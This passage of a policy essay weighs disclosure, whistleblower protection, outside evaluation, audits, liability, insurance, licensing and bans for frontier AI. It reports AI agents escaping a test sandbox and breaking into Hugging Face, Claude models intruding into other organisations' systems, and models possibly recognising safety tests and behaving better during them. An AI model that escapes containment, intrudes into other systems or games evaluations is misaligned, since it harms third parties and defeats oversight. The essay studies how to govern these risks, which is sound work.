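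Shen and colleagues recommend improving disclosure rather than abandoning it. They want each law to have one clear aim, a standard format and a specific agency with the money to enforce it. They would also design disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them. They argue that legislators should not require statements that nobody can verify unless the legislators also create a way to verify them.

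### Employees who know the report is wrong

An employee may know that a safety report is misleading long before an auditor does. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on their response.

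SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They would not cover a contractor, or an engineer on another team who came across a falsified result. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The title is too harsh, because an older California law already protects employees generally when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. SB 53 adds protection for safety staff who report a serious danger that breaks no law, which matters because few rules govern the industry's conduct.

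On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

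Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A developer has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them with good intentions. But even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 might not protect them, because its list of people employees can safely report to does not include outside evaluators such as METR. An employee with the same information would have been better protected taking it to the attorney general, though that office is less likely than METR to understand it.

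Whistleblowing also works only for dangers that someone inside the company has noticed, and OpenAI says it did not notice its agents' escape in July.

### Outside evaluators

Sharing records with an outsider can reveal failures that the developer has missed. In July, a search by Anthropic found three intrusions by its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

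Anthropic deserves credit for the second search and for publishing the fourth case, but nobody outside the company could have known that its July announcement was incomplete. Preparing records for METR exposed the error.

An evaluator's access depends largely on what the developer agrees to, and a developer that dislikes one evaluator's conclusions can invite a different one next time. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement that let it send the model tasks and gave it some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR publishes these terms, so readers can take them into account. It also refers readers to a separate assessment of Anthropic's research, for which the company gave it much more internal information.

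Better access would not stop models from recognising when they are being tested. AISI found that two earlier Claude models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues for giving evaluators deeper access partly for this reason. Evaluators who can only send a model tasks have to judge from its answers, but those who can examine its internal activity have some chance of detecting when it suspects a test without saying so.

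### Auditors and who pays them

Legislators have begun to make outside checks less dependent on goodwill. One example is Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. As first introduced in 2025, the bill would have let private bodies certify models and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. That would have given developers a reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

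The usual objection to private audits is that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

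The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different audit system for two years. They chose these plants' auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were writing down numbers that would pass. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most.

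So the objection is right about the ordinary arrangement, but the problem can be fixed. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. It also took place where the regulator could punish or even close plants, which gave them good reason to clean up once the readings became accurate.

A state could copy much of this for AI by charging developers a fee, choosing the auditors itself and having a second team repeat some of their tests. Repeating a test is in one respect easier for AI than for a factory, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first auditor examined, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day. Finding enough auditors would be harder, since many people with the right skills work for developers or hope to.

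AI auditors would also have no legal limit to check against. Auditors in Gujarat could compare each reading with one, but Illinois has not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

Repeating a check is less useful when the test itself is flawed. In Gujarat, a second technician could expose a false pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again. But if an AI model recognises a safety test and behaves better during it, two honest teams may get the same reassuring result. Auditors would therefore need both the test results and records of how the model behaves in ordinary work, including the developer's own internal use.

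## How approval, liability and bans compare with disclosure

Lawmakers who doubt that disclosure is enough can also require developers to get approval before releasing a model, make them pay for the harm they cause, or ban some kinds of development. Each of these can fail too, so it helps to compare them with disclosure on the same risks.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) compares safety regulation, which tells firms in advance what precautions to take, with liability, which makes them compensate people after harm occurs. Shavell argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing law mostly got this right by leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious health and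 environmental hazards directly.

### Shavell's four factors

Liability works best when the firm knows more than officials do, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows. AI developers know more about their models than any government does, but the gap is smaller than it looks. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its agents had escaped. Governments also know some things that developers don't, such as secrets about weapons, and they have few companies to study. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

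A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes is "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that this can happen to companies as well as individuals, since damages may exceed a firm's assets and insurance. A large developer could easily pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Victims must also find out who harmed them and prove it. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July announcement had not noticed that Anthropic's models had broken into their systems, so they could not have sued. People who lose money to an AI-written scam rarely learn which model wrote it, and each may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

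Liability costs little until something goes wrong, but then lawsuits take up the time of lawyers, courts and the people involved, which Shavell counts among the expenses of liability. A regulator costs money every year, even if there are no accidents. That yearly expense is a good reason not to license every small business, but it matters less for frontier AI because the regulator would supervise only a handful of companies.

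Liability is a good option for modest harms with an obvious culprit. The case for regulation is stronger when the harm could be enormous or hard to trace.

### A precaution that liability does not buy

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $200 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $500 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But the developer cannot lose more than its assets, so it expects to pay only $50 million and saves money by skipping the precaution.

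Shavell (1983) models this problem in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Suppose a firm spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best spending for society minimises x + p(x)h. The firm instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues it after an accident, y is its assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. The firm therefore takes only as much care as would be best for society if the harm were q × min(h, y). In the example, that amount is $50 billion if a lawsuit is certain and $25 billion if the chance is one in two.

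| Rule | Firm's expected loss if it skips the precaution | Does it spend the $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Whatever business or investment the report costs it | Only if that loss exceeds $200 million |
| Liability, with a lawsuit certain | $50 million | No |
| Liability, with an even chance of a lawsuit | $25 million | No |
| Liability plus $250 billion of insurance | $300 million | Yes, if the insurer charges careful firms less |
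| A standard that requires the precaution | Its right to operate | Yes, if officials know about the precaution and enforce the standard |

Some developers are much richer than this one. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth far more than $500 billion, so fear of lawsuits might be enough to make it take the precaution. But much of an AI company's value comes from expected future profits, and those expectations could collapse after a disaster. Victims might then recover much less than the company was worth the day before.

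In Shavell's model, regulators cannot tell how much harm each firm might do, so they set one standard based on the average. Safe firms then spend too much on precautions and dangerous firms too little. Combining regulation with liability often works better, because regulators can set a lower standard and the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if firms can pay for only a small part of the harm, or victims seldom sue, regulation alone does just as well. This suggests using both for ordinary AI accidents and relying mainly on standards for catastrophes.

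The model's assumption that every firm obeys the standard is optimistic. Many of the workers killed by methylene chloride had no respirator, even though OSHA required one. Lawmakers can also lose the benefit of combining regulation with liability if they let approval protect a firm from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that FDA approval blocks many injury claims over medical devices, but in 2009 it let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug.

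In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make liability work for catastrophes. If a small accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. Suppose the flaw in the example is 100 times as likely to cause a $10 million accident as the $500 billion disaster. Adding $5 billion to the damages for each small accident would raise the firm's expected liability by $500 million, enough to make it take the precaution.

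This approach has the advantage that the firm pays while it still has money. However, the court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The award would also be 500 times the harm done, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to insure against harm they could not afford to compensate. The developer in the example would need at least $150 billion of insurance, on top of its own $50 billion, for the precaution to be worth its cost.

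Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* describes early opposition to liability insurance from people who feared it would weaken the law's deterrent effect. Whether insurance has that effect depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose a $250 billion policy costs the developer $250 million a year whether or not it takes the precaution. The precaution then saves the developer only the $50 million it already expected to lose, so the developer still won't pay for it. If the insurer can check for the precaution and charge less when it is in place, the developer has a reason to take it.

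Nuclear power is the closest precedent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) discusses the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it. Each plant must carry its own insurance, and after a serious accident all the reactor owners contribute to a common fund. Together these would provide about $16 billion. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

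Reactor owners have a reason to care about each other's safety because they share the cost of accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. AI developers might also set up mutual inspections if each had to help pay for its rivals' accidents. But reactors also need a government licence, so their safety has never depended on insurance alone.

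Insurers would have to price AI risks without records of past catastrophes. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Anthropic has told its investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. A law requiring full cover would amount to a ban if nobody would sell that cover, while a law requiring less would leave much of the risk with the public.

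### Approval before release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing system that September. Two years later they introduced a bill to bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. In California, a proposed ballot measure called for a state commission with authority over the largest AI companies, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

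Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that the government is ready to license AI. They point out how hard it is to write a safety standard for a model without knowing what people will use it for. They also question whether agencies could supervise licence holders, and raise the possibility that licences would protect established companies from competition.

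Licensing may also regulate the wrong thing. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave much the same pointers towards a pandemic virus as a chatbot did, and suggested that controls on laboratories and their suppliers might be more effective. The comparison with Wikipedia now seems out of date, since Mythos 5.2 appeared to save teams a lot of time on biology problems in Anthropic's tests. But controls on suppliers still make sense, because someone planning a biological attack needs materials as well as advice. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that makes gene synthesis companies verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

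A regulator could start without defining a safe model. It can more easily specify how a company must isolate a hacking test from the internet than how dangerous a model may be. The FDA began reviewing drugs in 1938 by judging each company's evidence, long before it had detailed rules for clinical trials. Judging case by case can produce inconsistent decisions, but so can relying on a developer's own judgement.

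Approval would have to cover testing as well as release, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. A law that required approval only before a model went on sale would have allowed that test.

Delays and mistaken refusals also do harm, as they do with medicines. Suppose a one-month review would catch half of all disasters like the one in the example, for an expected benefit of $250 million per model. Anthropic's recent revenue is about $5.6 billion a month. If having a new model a month earlier is worth just 5% of that to the company and its customers, the delay costs $280 million, more than the review's expected benefit. But if the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit rises to $2.5 billion, far more than the delay costs. People who disagree about licensing often disagree about that probability, and nobody has a reliable estimate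 of it.

Altman's request for licensing may not have been selfless, because large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. Exempting small developers helps new companies start, but a growing company would still face the full cost when it became a serious competitor. With only five to ten American firms at the frontier, losing even one would matter.

Developers might also move to avoid a law. A law that covers research done in California gives companies a reason to do it in Texas. A law that covers everyone selling in California is harder to avoid, because few developers would give up their customers there. The EU's REACH rules work this way for chemicals. But rules on sales do not control what a developer does with an unreleased model in another country, or stop people from downloading a model that someone else has published. National rules would be harder to avoid than state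 rules, and an international agreement would be harder still.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid some of these problems by regulating companies. Their case against regulating models relies partly on o1, which OpenAI released shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. o1 did better when it had more computing power to work through each question. The smaller o1-mini could outperform many leading models at coding, but almost certainly used too little computing power in training for the bill to cover it.

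Even measuring the computing power used to train a model is difficult. Officials would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the power used to generate artificial training data. A developer could arrange its work to stay just below the threshold, and different states could reach different answers about the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest instead applying the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. Regulators could then examine how the whole company manages risk, including whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

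Such rules could cover the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, because they would apply regardless of when OpenAI planned to release a model. Banking already works roughly this way. Officials limit how much risk a bank may take and examine how its managers control that risk, but they do not approve each loan.

The proposal leaves open how strict the rules should be. A company-based law could require only reports, as much of SB 53 does, or it could require a licence. A spending threshold could miss a company that copied its rivals' methods and built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules based on models may be appropriate, particularly once models show clearly dangerous properties. A law could therefore regulate the biggest spenders and still restrict any model with such properties, whoever built it.

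### The federal and California orders

The federal government has chosen voluntary review. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify for review. Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says that its section on these reviews does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

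Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order because of concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, reports that officials had previously considered a 90-day review. It adds that developers may find it hard to refuse even a voluntary review, because refusing could damage their reputations and attract national security scrutiny.

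The review can draw on existing voluntary agreements, under which a federal standards centre tests models before release for risks involving hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These tests give officials information that they could not get from a published report. But the order gives officials no power to stop a release, even if they find a serious danger.

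California is considering stronger rules. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Governor Newsom asked state agencies to advise him by November 16 on changes to the law. The order placed no new duties on developers. The ideas under consideration included placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories, having outsiders verify the safety documents that developers must already file, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making developers report more incidents in which they lose control. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, traces the kill switch to SB 1047.

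The Governor of California announced the resulting recommendations, including the emergency shutdown power, in November, but the legislature has not yet passed them. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to pursue legislation quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could still interfere. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that members of both parties had drafted a bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

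A kill switch works only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped, so it could not have switched them off or alerted the state to order a shutdown. The switch might also fail to stop a stolen copy of the model running elsewhere. An emergency power therefore needs good monitoring, prompt reporting and strong protection for model weights.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

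On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

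A ban does not depend on a developer's ability to pay for a disaster, as liability does, or on a test that a model cannot recognise, as approval does. But it also stops useful models that would have done no harm. That is easier to justify for a paint stripper with safer substitutes than for a technology that people use in medicine, education and science. A narrower ban, such as the limit on recursive self-improvement that California is considering, would stop fewer useful models.

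The nonprofits also face legal obstacles. Private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, though California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by ruling that an organisation can count staff time it had to divert to deal with an unlawful practice. The court hearing the case would still have to decide whether developing a dangerous model is an unfair practice before the model has hurt anyone. It would then have to say where advanced development begins, which legislators have struggled to do with computing thresholds. An order would bind only the five companies, so their competitors could carry on.

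### How disclosure supports the other tools

The companies' public warnings gave the nonprofits evidence for their case. Disclosure can also give evidence to accident victims, who usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 case in which an American court held a tugboat's owner responsible for not providing a working radio, even though most tugboats lacked one. A developer therefore cannot excuse a badly built sandbox by showing that its rivals' sandboxes are just as bad. If one company publishes an affordable way to contain its agents, someone harmed by another company's agent can ask why that company did not do the same.

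Insurers could use safety records to decide whom to cover and how much to charge. Kierans and colleagues describe nuclear industry research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and help it get insurance. An insurer covering AI developers would need more than a published framework, because a developer has a reason to exaggerate its safety if doing so lowers its premiums. The insurer could demand access to test results and incident logs as a condition of cover, and refuse to pay claims if the developer had lied.

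Reports can also trigger stricter rules. For example, a law could require a developer that loses control of its agents five times in a year to stop testing them without filters until an outside verifier has approved its sandbox. Officials would not need to decide in advance that all such testing was too dangerous, and careful developers could continue. Like other reporting duties, this one could discourage developers from looking for escapes, so the law would have to require continuous monitoring and punish an unreported escape much more heavily than a reported one.
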